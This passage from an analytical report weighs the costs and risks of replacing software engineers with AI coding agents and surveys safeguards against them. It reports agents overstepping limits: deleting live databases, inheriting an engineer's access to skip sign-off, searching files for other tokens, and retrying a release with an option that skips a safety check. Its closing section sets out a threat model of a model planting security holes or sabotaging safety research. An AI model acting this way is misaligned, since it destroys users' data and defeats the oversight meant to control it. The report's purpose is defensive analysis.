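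GitHub promoted this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because teammates also reviewed the work and built the code that connects the runtime to other programs. The $120,000 AI bill doesn't include their time, but the saving would still be large if it were counted. Five engineers at $250,000 each would cost $1.25 million for a year. The AI bill plus three weeks of Toub's time at the same salary comes to about $135,000. Even if the teammates' help cost another $135,000, the total would be about a fifth of the cost of the five engineers.

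Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, was larger than most firms' products, at 535,496 lines of a language called Zig. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how its creator moved it to Rust in 11 days in May with up to 64 Claude agents working at once. The process had four main stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide for the other agents.
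2. Agents tried the guide on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. One agent translated each file. Two others saw only the proposed change, with none of the first agent's reasoning, and had to look for reasons why it was wrong.
4. Agents kept fixing the new version until it passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes over a million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions.

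The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the job, which would have cost $750,000 at the salary used above. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an early version of Claude Fable 5, so this is a supplier's account of its own product. But the code is public, and outsiders can run it.

Neither company presented its rewrite as a way to cut staff. Sumner says the team would never have done the rewrite by hand and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. "Wages saved" in the saving formula would therefore be zero for Bun. Bun got a better program for $165,000, which is a good argument for keeping engineers who know which rewrites are worth doing.

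Rewrites also suit agents unusually well. Engineer's Codex points out that the old program serves as a specification, although agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. A new product has no old version to check against. In *Grit*, Chacon reports another successful rewrite, a version of Git written by agents that passed all of Git's own tests.

AI's results are more modest in everyday maintenance. Over ten months, Microsoft used Copilot's coding agent on .NET, a large and heavily used codebase. The agent opened 878 pull requests. The team merged 535 of them (61%), but someone had to review the rest as well.

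### How the rewritten software held up

Bun appears to have become more reliable. The Rust version fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig release, and by July Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite introduced. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) inspected an installed copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it contained the unreleased version.

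Some of the 19 faults show what a huge test suite can miss. In one case, a line of code was inside a kind of check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of release builds, so the line was left out too. The feature worked in developers' test builds but broke in the release.

The 11 days also end at the merge, and customers got the first stable version 14 weeks later, on 20 August. In the complaint *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, long-time user Piirainen lists a series of missed release dates starting with 7 July and counts more than 5,000 open pull requests. The team used the time for more than repairs, since Bun (2026) lists many new features and over 2,900 fixed issues in that release. But the $165,000 excludes the cost of those 14 weeks. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) reports that a further release in October fixed 166 issues, though a project this size would have had bugs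 to fix in either language.

Customers also had to do a little work to upgrade. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) ("Bun 1.3 to 1.4 migration log") describes four things that broke in one developer's projects. All four were easy to fix, and some came from deliberately stricter rules rather than mistakes in the rewrite.

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub replaced its runtime piece by piece, in 128 pull requests, and kept releasing new versions throughout. This was safer than one large switch, because a fault in a new piece could appear while the rest of the old system still worked. Downie (2026) writes in *Making the migration affordable* that the existing tests ran against the new code all along. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was three to six times as fast in its standard form. But speed benchmarks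 are weak evidence of reliability, and Jovanović notes that nobody read all 800,000 lines. The migration's success will depend mostly on how easily GitHub's engineers can repair that code in a few years.

### AI bills that outgrew their budgets

GitHub and Bun each paid for a single project, so they could compare the bill with the result. Spending is harder to predict for a firm that uses agents every day.

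For years, suppliers hid this uncertainty by charging a fixed monthly price. That worked while people asked short questions, but an agent can work for hours on one request. *GitHub Copilot Tokenpocalypse, Bun's Rust Port Hint & Karpathy's Three New Horizons* (2026) reports an extreme example from before GitHub changed its prices. A developer on a $40 monthly plan estimated that 15 messages had used $221 worth of AI. The plan allowed 1,500 messages, which at the same rate would have used about $22,000 worth.

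On 1 June 2026, GitHub began charging for all Copilot plans by the amount of text processed (*The Agentic Bill Comes Due*). A journalist who is not a programmer, and uses Copilot to write about it, nearly exhausted a month's allowance on the first day and expected a $180 bill for June (*Slammed by Copilot Usage-Based Billing on Day 1*, Visual Studio Magazine, 2026). The State of AI collected two larger projections, with monthly bills rising from $29 to nearly $750 and from about $50 to roughly $3,000. Cursor apologised and issued refunds after a similar price change in 2025, and one developer reported $350 in extra charges in a week, according to *VS Code 1.118's Token Cuts Make Copilot's Billing Switch a Harder Sell*.

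These are individuals' bills, some of them only projections, and people with very high bills are the most likely to post them. Evidence about companies is thinner. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says some organisations have already cut back on AI because of usage costs, but it names none. Cutting back would be harder for a firm that has dismissed its developers.

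The choice of agent and task can affect cost as much as the list price does. *How 20 Vercel AI SDK tickets drove the agent cost gap* (Dolezal, 2026) compared two agents on the same 49 coding tasks. Claude Code cost an estimated $44.00 and OpenAI's Codex $27.29, and the whole difference came from the larger tasks. These figures are for attempting the tasks, whether or not the code was good, and they come from a company that sells tools for coding agents.

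At 90 cents a task, Claude Code cost about as much as 26 seconds of an engineer's time at $250,000 a year. With tasks this cheap, even doubling the price would hardly matter. The $300,000 in the worked case, or $60,000 for each remaining engineer, allows for much heavier use, such as agents that run for hours or check each other's work. A firm's bill can therefore grow several times over because its agents do more, even if prices stay the same.

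### Whether present prices will last

Before Anthropic published its accounts, Forrester argued that suppliers were still partly subsidising AI use and would have to stop once they answered to public shareholders. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 make a sudden doubling of prices look unlikely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Prices about 3% higher would have covered that loss if customers had bought the same amount. The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

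Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Competition seems a plausible reason for the lower prices, and it should keep protecting customers as long as several suppliers sell models of similar quality.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because it had to buy expensive computing at short notice. It expects to replace this with cheaper long-term capacity, but it has committed to spending about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If growth slows further, Anthropic will need another way to cover that spending, and an obvious one is to raise prices for customers who can't easily leave.

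Company-wide results can also hide large differences between customers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges rather than subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A supplier can make money overall while losing money on its heaviest subscribers, whose prices are the most likely to jump.

Forrester advises firms to avoid long contracts so that they can switch suppliers. But a firm with few developers, like the one in the worked case, may need a two-year fixed-price contract more than the freedom to switch, because the contract would protect it if prices doubled.

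### The Moonwell loss

So far, few publicly reported losses have been traced to particular AI-written code. One of the clearest cases is at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service. Borrowers deposit one currency as security for a loan in another. If the deposit becomes worth too little, anyone can repay part of the loan and take the deposit at a discount. A program called an oracle supplies Moonwell with the value of each currency.

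On 15 February 2026, a change to the oracle began pricing a currency called cbETH at $1.12, when its market price was around $2,200. The code had used the exchange rate between cbETH and another currency, ether, as though it were a price in dollars. Automated traders took 1,096 cbETH from borrowers whose deposits now looked almost worthless, while other people borrowed cbETH against tiny deposits. Moonwell's team limited new borrowing within minutes. But Moonwell's rules required a vote and a five-day wait before anyone could correct the price, so the seizures continued.

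The DeFi protocol Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in loans that nobody would repay. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) records the loss as harm from an AI system. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that the pull request for the code named Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author alongside one of Moonwell's main developers.

Moonwell evidently had trouble catching wrong prices, whoever wrote the code. The security auditor who first blamed Claude for Moonwell's loss later said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, as Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports. A test that compared the new price with the market would have caught that mistake. Moonwell had also lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025, before Claude Opus 4.6 existed, when its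 oracle mispriced a different asset. Protos counts a third failure and puts the total at over $7 million in six months.

The size of the loss still matters for the formula. The agent saved Moonwell's developer at most a few days' work, worth perhaps $3,000. A firm would need about 600 such savings to cover one loss of this size.

### Who pays when AI-written code causes harm

At Moonwell, the cost fell on the service and on the borrowers who lost their deposits. A firm usually can't recover such a loss from its AI supplier. Under their standard business terms, suppliers generally don't promise that the output is correct. They also exclude lost profits and limit their total liability, often to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. In the worked case, that limit is $300,000 for a $5 million incident. Several suppliers promise to defend customers against copyright claims over AI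 output, but that promise doesn't cover the loss of a database.

A customer's losses can far exceed the supplier's liability under their contract. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike forced Delta Air Lines to cancel thousands of flights. Delta put its losses at $500 million, but CrowdStrike said their contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed its claim of gross negligence to go ahead. A liability limit may therefore fail if the supplier was grossly negligent, but the customer could spend years in court before receiving any compensation.

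The firm's own customers can claim compensation from it, subject to their contract, and saying that an AI wrote the code would not help the firm. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay. The case concerned advice rather than code, but a court would probably treat faulty software the same way.

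The European Union's new Product Liability Directive strengthens consumers' claims. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. A person who suffers harm must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply. They can also make presumptions in the claimant's favour when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Companies cannot use their terms of service to avoid this liability.

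The directive covers a narrower range of harm than most software failures cause:

| Failure | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| An update to a heating controller starts a fire in a home | Yes, for injury and property damage |
| A photo app erases a family's pictures | Yes, for the destroyed data |
| A car rental company loses its bookings, as PocketOS's customers did | No, because only people can claim and the data were for business use |
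| An online shop goes down and customers miss a sale | No, because this is purely a financial loss |

A firm that sells software counts as its manufacturer whether people or agents wrote the code. An AI supplier could share the liability if its model runs inside the product as a component. A coding agent that only helped to write the product is probably not a component, although no court has yet had the chance to decide. If it isn't, the firm would have to pay the consumer and try to recover the money under its contract with the supplier, where the $300,000 limit would apply.

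### Gaps in insurance

Insurance could cover losses that the supplier won't. A firm would typically need several policies: general liability for injuries and property damage, professional liability for customers' financial losses, and cyber insurance for security breaches and some outages. In the worked case, if a policy paid all but $1 million of the $5 million incident, the yearly chance of an incident could rise by 70 percentage points before the expected loss exceeded the saving, compared with 14 points without the policy. Premiums would lower the 70-point figure. Losing its cover would therefore hurt the firm far more than a doubling of AI prices.

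Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from their coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, had already drafted a much broader exclusion, covering any actual or alleged use of AI, for professional liability policies and policies that protect directors. If AI agents write most of a firm's code, an insurer using that wording could refuse almost any claim about the firm's software.

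Insurers do not have to adopt these exclusions, and a firm can negotiate. Some also sell separate cover for AI errors, as Armilla began to do with Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025. Older policies that do not mention AI may still pay, but a firm should check before an incident. Insurers could reasonably argue that a company that replaced half its reviewers with AI had changed the risk, especially if it never told them.

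### The price of rehiring

Oracle's severance and other restructuring costs came to roughly $88,000 for each job it cut in fiscal 2026. At that rate, the firm in the worked case would pay $440,000 to dismiss five engineers. The yearly figures do not include this cost.

Suppose the firm later hires five replacements. Recruiters charge a fifth of the first year's salary, or $250,000 for all five. The new engineers work at half their eventual speed for six months while they learn the codebase, which costs another $312,500. Severance and rehiring together come to about $1 million, so the firm must go 17 months without the five engineers to break even. If it hires the replacements after a year, it loses about $300,000, even if there is no incident.

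Most documented reversals, such as Klarna's, come from customer service. In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had linked to an AI voice bot and admitted it had been wrong to think it no longer needed the roles. These cases show that managers can misjudge what AI will replace, but they are a weak guide to how often firms will want their developers back, because customers complain about a bad phone service within weeks, while a codebase that nobody understands may cause no trouble until the first serious outage.

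Reversals of developer job cuts may also be harder to see. A firm can bring people back as contractors, hire in a cheaper country or advertise the old job under a new title, and none of these would appear as rehiring.

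## Safeguards inside the firm and which failures they stop

Suppose an agent at the online shop writes code that lets customers correct a delivery address. The firm can catch a mistake at several points before the code reaches every customer, and it has a few ways to limit the damage afterwards. Each safeguard slows the work and misses some failures.

### Access tokens and the staging copy

The agent first needs an access token. If the token lets it edit code but not touch the live database, a command to delete that database will fail. This limit does not prevent bugs in the code. Setting limits also takes time, because somebody has to work out what access each task requires, and an agent with too little access can't finish its task. Once a firm has built the system, issuing tokens takes almost no time. At Uber, 99% of identity-token exchanges finish within 40 milliseconds, according to Port's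 *Inside the Software Factory*.

A limited access token does not restrict an agent that can find a broader one, as happened at PocketOS, or use a person's permissions. Before the AWS outage of December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited the access of the engineer overseeing it, which let it skip the usual sign-off by several people, according to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS*.

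Amazon gives each agent its own identity so that the logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions. Each agent also has a maximum set of permissions, which a further policy narrows to suit the task.

Railway offers agents a connection that leaves no token on the customer's computer. The customer signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the tokens soon expire. An agent using this connection can still misuse a tool it has permission to use, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the agent cannot "go rogue" because it has only a fixed set of tools.

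The agent then tries its code on staging. If staging has its own database and passwords, a mistake there damages only a test copy. Replit introduced this separation after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live data. Railway lets administrators restrict an environment so that other members can release code to it but cannot see its settings or passwords. This restriction would not stop an agent that has an administrator's access.

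Someone has to maintain the staging copy and keep it similar to the live system. Stricter isolation takes more work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which confine an agent to a closed area of the computer, as safe but laborious, because developers must configure each new ability and many tasks need network access. Staging also misses faults that appear only under real traffic, such as the one behind Microsoft's November outage.

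### Instructions and permissions

A firm can also write "never delete live data" in the agent's prompt. This takes a minute and slows nothing down, but it is much weaker than withholding permission to delete the data. The instruction is only one part of the model's input, along with the task, the code and any error messages, so it only makes a deletion less likely. A permission check runs in a separate program, which blocks the command regardless of how the model interpreted its task.

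Suppose an AI agent has been told not to delete live data. If it comes close to doing so 100 times a year and follows the instruction 99% of the time, it will delete live data about once a year. A firm with 50 such agents should expect a deletion almost every week. If the agents have no way to delete live data, the expected number of deletions is zero.

PocketOS's written rules prohibited destructive commands, and Lemkin's code freeze was apparently only an instruction. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In another case, an agent's release failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

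Instructions still help when they give a reason. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that an agent can keep trying to delete and recreate a database, and that if it is told only that it lacks permission, it looks for another route. According to The Next Web, he said that explaining how the deletion would disrupt production had brought "dramatically better results", though he gave no figures. An explanation may stop the agent from looking for another access token, which a permission check cannot do.

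### Why people stop reading approval requests

Many firms rely on a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026); an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests they read plans more closely than repeated requests to run commands, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

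Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work without telling them what the study measured. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The study then compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones.

| | People | Automated check |
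|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Commands that only this checker stopped | 6 | 800 |
| Change during a session | Fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more requests | None |

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting a live database would probably do better. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and was arguing for a new default. Even so, a rate of 13.6% would have to improve a lot before approval by a tired person became a good safeguard.

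The automated check caught 937 commands and let 116 through. Adding the testers' decisions would have caught only six of those 116, for a total of 943. If the testers and the check had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of them.

In the earlier expected-loss example, an agent's mistakes cost $200 a day when the firm's checks stopped 95% of harmful actions. With approval as the only check, the mistakes would cost about $3,460 a day if it stopped harmful actions as often as the testers did, and $440 if it stopped them as often as the automated check did.

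Brandwine compared approving agents' actions to answering alarms in an emergency room. New nurses respond to every alarm, but after weeks of false ones they become less careful and eventually miss a real emergency. He said people who approve agents' actions also start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A firm that requires approval for everything may therefore end up with less oversight than one that rarely requires it.

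The automated check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped. Usually it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a shared history of changes. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or about eight a day for an agent that takes 2,000. However, the check receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations, so a false report from the agent cannot affect its result.

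Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

### Approval scaled to the possible damage

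People read more carefully when they have fewer requests. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person spends five seconds on each, approval takes almost three hours. If only the riskiest 20 reach a person, a full minute on each takes 20 minutes. The online shop might use rules like these:

| Change | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Wording of a button | Automated checks |
| Rules for correcting an address | One reviewer who knows the warehouse system |
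| Payment code | Two reviewers |
| Deleting customer records | Two people and a 48-hour wait |

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him.

The rules fail if somebody puts a dangerous change in a low-risk category, or if a change can reach production without going through them. They also use up reviewers' time. The ten reviewers in the earlier example can read 8,000 of the 16,000 lines that agents write each day. If two people each read the riskiest 1,600 lines, the team has time to read only a third of the rest.

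### Amazon's approval rules

After the AWS outage in December 2025, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack pointed out that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covered access by AI agents.

The retail outages of March 2026 led Amazon to adopt stricter rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of its shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that for 90 days engineers working on about 335 critical systems would need two reviewers and would have to record each change in an internal approval tool. They also had to use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules.

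Accounts differ on whether Amazon also made a rule specifically for AI. The Financial Times reported that Treadwell's briefing note required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, and in a public statement it called reports of new approval rules for engineers using AI tools false. The 90-day programme is compatible with this denial if it covered every change to the critical systems, whether or not AI was used. The senior approval requirement is harder to reconcile with the denial, but the note may have described a plan that Amazon changed or never put into effect.

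A rule for all changes is probably better. The outage of 5 March caused far more lost orders than the one linked to Amazon's AI tool. According to internal documents cited by NDTV, it followed a production change that someone had released without the formal documentation and approval process. Software that blocks the release of any change without a recorded approval might have prevented the outage, but a third reviewer would not have.

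Two reviewers might also have missed the mistake that Amazon does link to AI, in which an engineer followed advice drawn from an outdated wiki. To catch it, at least one of them would have had to know that the wiki was out of date.

### Uber's systems for agent-written code

By March 2026, Uber had built close to a dozen internal systems to handle code from agents, according to Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*. More than 70% of its pull requests now come from agents, writes Uday Kiran Medisetty, an engineer there. The main systems cover several stages of a change:

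- **Writing.** Minion runs agents in the background. Its share of production pull requests rose from 11% in May to about 15% in October, Port reports.
- **Testing.** AutoCover generates tests and writes 11% of Uber's new ones.
- **Review.** uReview checks code automatically, as ZenML's *Building Internal AI Agent Infrastructure for Software Development at Scale* (2026) describes. Code Inbox, which Klaric covers, helps assign human reviewers and includes risk profiles.
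- **Records and spending.** Requests to AI models pass through a gateway that links each one to a project, user and team, according to AI Engineer (2026). It keeps audit logs and applies spending limits.

After an incident, investigators can use the gateway to trace what an agent did without relying on the agent's own summary. Code Inbox could help reviewers spend their time on the changes that need it. But if related models write the code, the tests and the first review, they may all miss the same fault.

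Orosz noted that Uber, in measuring the effect of AI, reported that heavy users produced 52% more pull requests but did not mention quality. The October figures also measure use, so they show that a large company can run these controls at high volume, but not that the controls prevent incidents.

### Tests that the agent did not write

The firm's release software can run tests that someone other than the AI agent wrote from the original request. These tests can catch a wrong assumption that the agent has repeated in its own tests. Because the release software runs them, the agent cannot falsely report that they passed, but it must also be unable to edit them.

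Writing the tests takes time, perhaps half a day for the address change. They miss faults when their author shares the agent's misunderstanding or doesn't think of the case that goes wrong. Orosz found a simple example on Anthropic's Claude website in March. If a customer began typing as soon as the page appeared, the text vanished about a second later, when the subscription data loaded. He complained publicly, and the fault was gone three days later. A person who opened the page and started typing would have found it at once. Orosz assumes that AI wrote much of the site, but nobody has shown that it introduced this fault.

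Tests are also bad at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one request in a million, a thousand random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding it, but it will occur about ten times a day in a service that handles ten million requests daily. AWS is trying to find such faults by combining AI with automated reasoning, which uses logic to check a program's possible behaviour instead of trying examples one at a time. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes the use of this approach on open-source software. Automated reasoning can check only the properties that people have specified, so it would not reveal that the shop had asked for the wrong address rule.

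### Gradual release and rollback

The shop can give the new version to 1% of customers, watch for problems, and then give it to more. A fault that breaks every order will do about a hundredth of the damage it would have done in a full release. For rarer faults, the benefit depends on how many orders the new version handles:

**chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^orders**

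Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day and the new code sends one parcel in 1,000 to the wrong address. If 1% of customers get the new version, it handles 100 orders a day and has a 10% chance of misdirecting even one parcel in that time. If 10% of customers get it, the chance is 63%. The shop could wait longer at each stage, but then a change that an agent wrote in ten minutes might take a week to reach everyone.

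Gradual release fails to catch a fault when nothing triggers it during the trial. Woodruff describes a faulty Microsoft fix that did no harm for over three months, until traffic that triggered the fault arrived. Gradual release also can't stop an agent from acting directly on a live database, because that action never passes through the release process.

If customers report problems, a rollback can remove the new code within minutes. Preparing for one adds little delay to a release, but developers have to keep the old version compatible with data that the new one has changed. A rollback cannot undo effects outside the software, such as parcels that have already shipped. It also works poorly on a fault that entered production months ago, because later changes may depend on the same code.

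### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Delayed deletion hides data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to every deletion made through its dashboard or API, and it delays deleting the backups too. If an agent repeated PocketOS's request today, it would cause an outage, but the customer could undo the deletion.

The firm pays for two more days of storage and waits longer to erase data it no longer wants. The delay is useless if nobody notices the deletion within 48 hours, which could easily happen over a holiday weekend. It also covers only the kind of deletion it was built for. Railway customer docrocket-mad describes in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* how a command run inside the database erased a business's bookings and financial records but left the volume in place. A reply explained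 that this was very different from the PocketOS case, where the agent had deleted the whole volume.

Backups can cover both cases if the agent cannot reach them. They should be with a different provider or in a separate account, and no token available to the agent should be able to delete them. The shop would lose whatever had changed since the last copy, so a daily backup puts up to 24 hours of orders at risk. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may also be incomplete.

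After the deletion, Jer Crane called for stricter confirmations, tokens with narrower scopes, proper backups, simple recovery and guardrails for agents, Computing reports. Railway acted quickly on recovery but has done less about tokens, promising in April only to review how customers choose them. At the time, its Guardrails feature had two policies, which restricted public web domains and network connections and would not have stopped the deletion.

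### Owners and reviewers

Technical safeguards need people who will act on them. A named owner for each system decides who can change it, answers reviewers' questions and takes responsibility when it fails. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of practitioners would pause a review of AI-written code because its ownership was unclear, compared with 14.6% for human-written code.

Amazon's traditional rule is "you build it, you own it", and All Things Distributed's *A return to two-pizza culture* (2026) describes a small team building an AI product under that rule. Brandwine extends it to agents, so whoever deploys an agent is responsible for any outage it causes. This gives people a reason to be careful about the permissions they grant agents, but someone who owns 20 agent-written systems may be unable to explain any of them.

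Open-source projects are writing similar rules. Research cited by Rahman and colleagues found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories had a policy on AI. Of these policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure of AI use. Disclosure helps reviewers decide which changes to check more closely, but it relies on honesty and does not improve the code. Requiring a person to explain and maintain the change does more to protect reviewers' time.

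A firm can also limit how much each reviewer has to read. At 400 lines an hour for two hours a day, the limit would be 800 lines a day. Half of the 16,000 lines in the example would then have to wait, and the queue would grow by 8,000 lines every day unless the firm also told its agents to write less. Managers under pressure to deliver would be tempted to raise the limit.

Performance targets can undermine such a limit. Orosz reports that Meta's managers consider how much AI each engineer uses when they assess performance. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that Amazon, by contrast, has revised its guidance to tell engineers to recognise when AI does not help. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that the company's role guidelines stress results for customers over the amount of AI used.

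### Drills, minimum staffing and an exit plan

In an incident drill without AI, engineers diagnose and repair a simulated failure with their agents turned off. The drill gives them practice and reveals which systems nobody understands. Half a day every quarter for the five remaining engineers in the earlier cost example would take 80 hours a year, worth about $10,000. The drills would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of a $5 million incident by 0.2 percentage points. Engineers learn less from a drill if they all know the answer in advance or if the firm only practises on systems that people wrote.

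A minimum staffing rule has to cover what engineers know as well as how many there are. Suppose each engineer who can repair the payment system is unreachable 10% of the time because of sleep, illness or holidays. If the firm has one such engineer, nobody is available for one incident in ten. With two, this falls to one in 100, and with three to one in 1,000, provided their absences are unrelated. Keeping these engineers means paying wages the firm had hoped to save. The firm also has to check that they can still do the repair.

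An exit plan sets out how the firm would work without its AI supplier. It should name a replacement model, the person who can approve the switch, and the work that would stop. To test the plan, one team could use the replacement for a day each quarter. At the failure rates from Amazon's comparison of Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5, a trial with 50 tasks would produce about ten more failures than usual, or about 40 hours of extra work if each took four hours to repair.

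A written plan may overlook suppliers that depend on one another. On 19 May 2026, an action by Google Cloud took down Railway's whole platform. The outage cleared Railway's caches (temporary stores of reusable data), so its systems sent more requests to GitHub. GitHub then limited those requests, which temporarily blocked logins and new builds. In its incident report, Railway took responsibility for a design that let one provider's action stop everything. A firm that tested only the loss of its main supplier would probably not discover such a chain of failures.

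### Matching safeguards to failures

The table assumes that each safeguard works as intended. "Partly" means that it catches some cases or limits the damage.

| Safeguard | Destructive command | Subtle defect | False report | Supplier outage | Lost expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access tokens | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Separate staging | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Approval scaled to damage | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
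| Independent tests | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Gradual release | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Rollback | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Delayed deletion and separate backups | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Named owner | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Limit on changes per reviewer | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Drills without AI | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
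| Minimum staffing | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Tested exit plan | No | No | No | Yes | No |

No safeguard in the table fully stops subtle defects, so a firm has to combine several. If review catches half of the defects, independent tests catch half of the rest, and gradual release catches half of what remains, one in eight still reaches all customers. The share would be higher if the three safeguards tended to miss the same defects.

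The cheapest safeguards are those against destructive commands. A small firm can restrict its access tokens and set up a separate backup in a few days without hiring anyone. Protection against supplier outages and lost expertise depends mostly on keeping enough developers, so it conflicts with the plan to replace them.

### Evidence that safeguards reduce incidents

The best measurements cover only single steps. In Anthropic's test, an automated check stopped more dangerous commands than people did, and Railway's delay makes one kind of deletion reversible. Neither shows how much a firm's incidents or losses would fall.

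Amazon does not appear to have published incident counts from before and after its 90-day programme. Even if incidents fell, the programme might not be the reason. Amazon introduced it after four serious incidents in a single week, and a week that unusual would probably have been followed by better ones anyway. Several rules also took effect at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not show which of them helped.

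Rahman and colleagues cite a study which found that open-source projects with AI policies had more disclosure, richer review discussions and differences in code quality. The policies may not have caused these differences, since projects that write them may already have more careful maintainers. DORA's 2025 report, which AWS quotes, describes AI as an amplifier of an organisation's existing strengths and dysfunctions. If that is right, a safeguard that works at a disciplined company may do much less at one that adopts it but doesn't follow it.

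A firm can test its safeguards before an incident occurs. It can try to delete a dummy record in production with the agent's token, plant a harmless fault in a pull request, and time how long it takes to restore yesterday's backup on a spare server. It can also put an obviously dangerous command into an approval request, as Anthropic did, and count how many of its staff click "approve".

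## What companies must disclose and regulators require

Customers, investors and regulators usually learn about a firm's safeguards only from what it publishes or what the law makes it report. Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 80% of merged code, has published unusually detailed assessments of the risk of depending on AI for engineering. Every few months, it assesses what could happen if the model misused its role in writing code.

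### The concern in Anthropic's risk reports

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers an AI model that writes much of the critical code at a powerful organisation, such as an AI developer or a government. The model could use its access to plant security holes, distort safety research or leave hidden flaws for a later model to exploit. Anthropic thought this very unlikely where models can't reliably do complex work and people closely review what they do, but "highly plausible" where models do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Firms that have replaced developers with agents are closer to the second case, although Anthropic is concerned with catastrophic harm rather than business losses such as a lost database.

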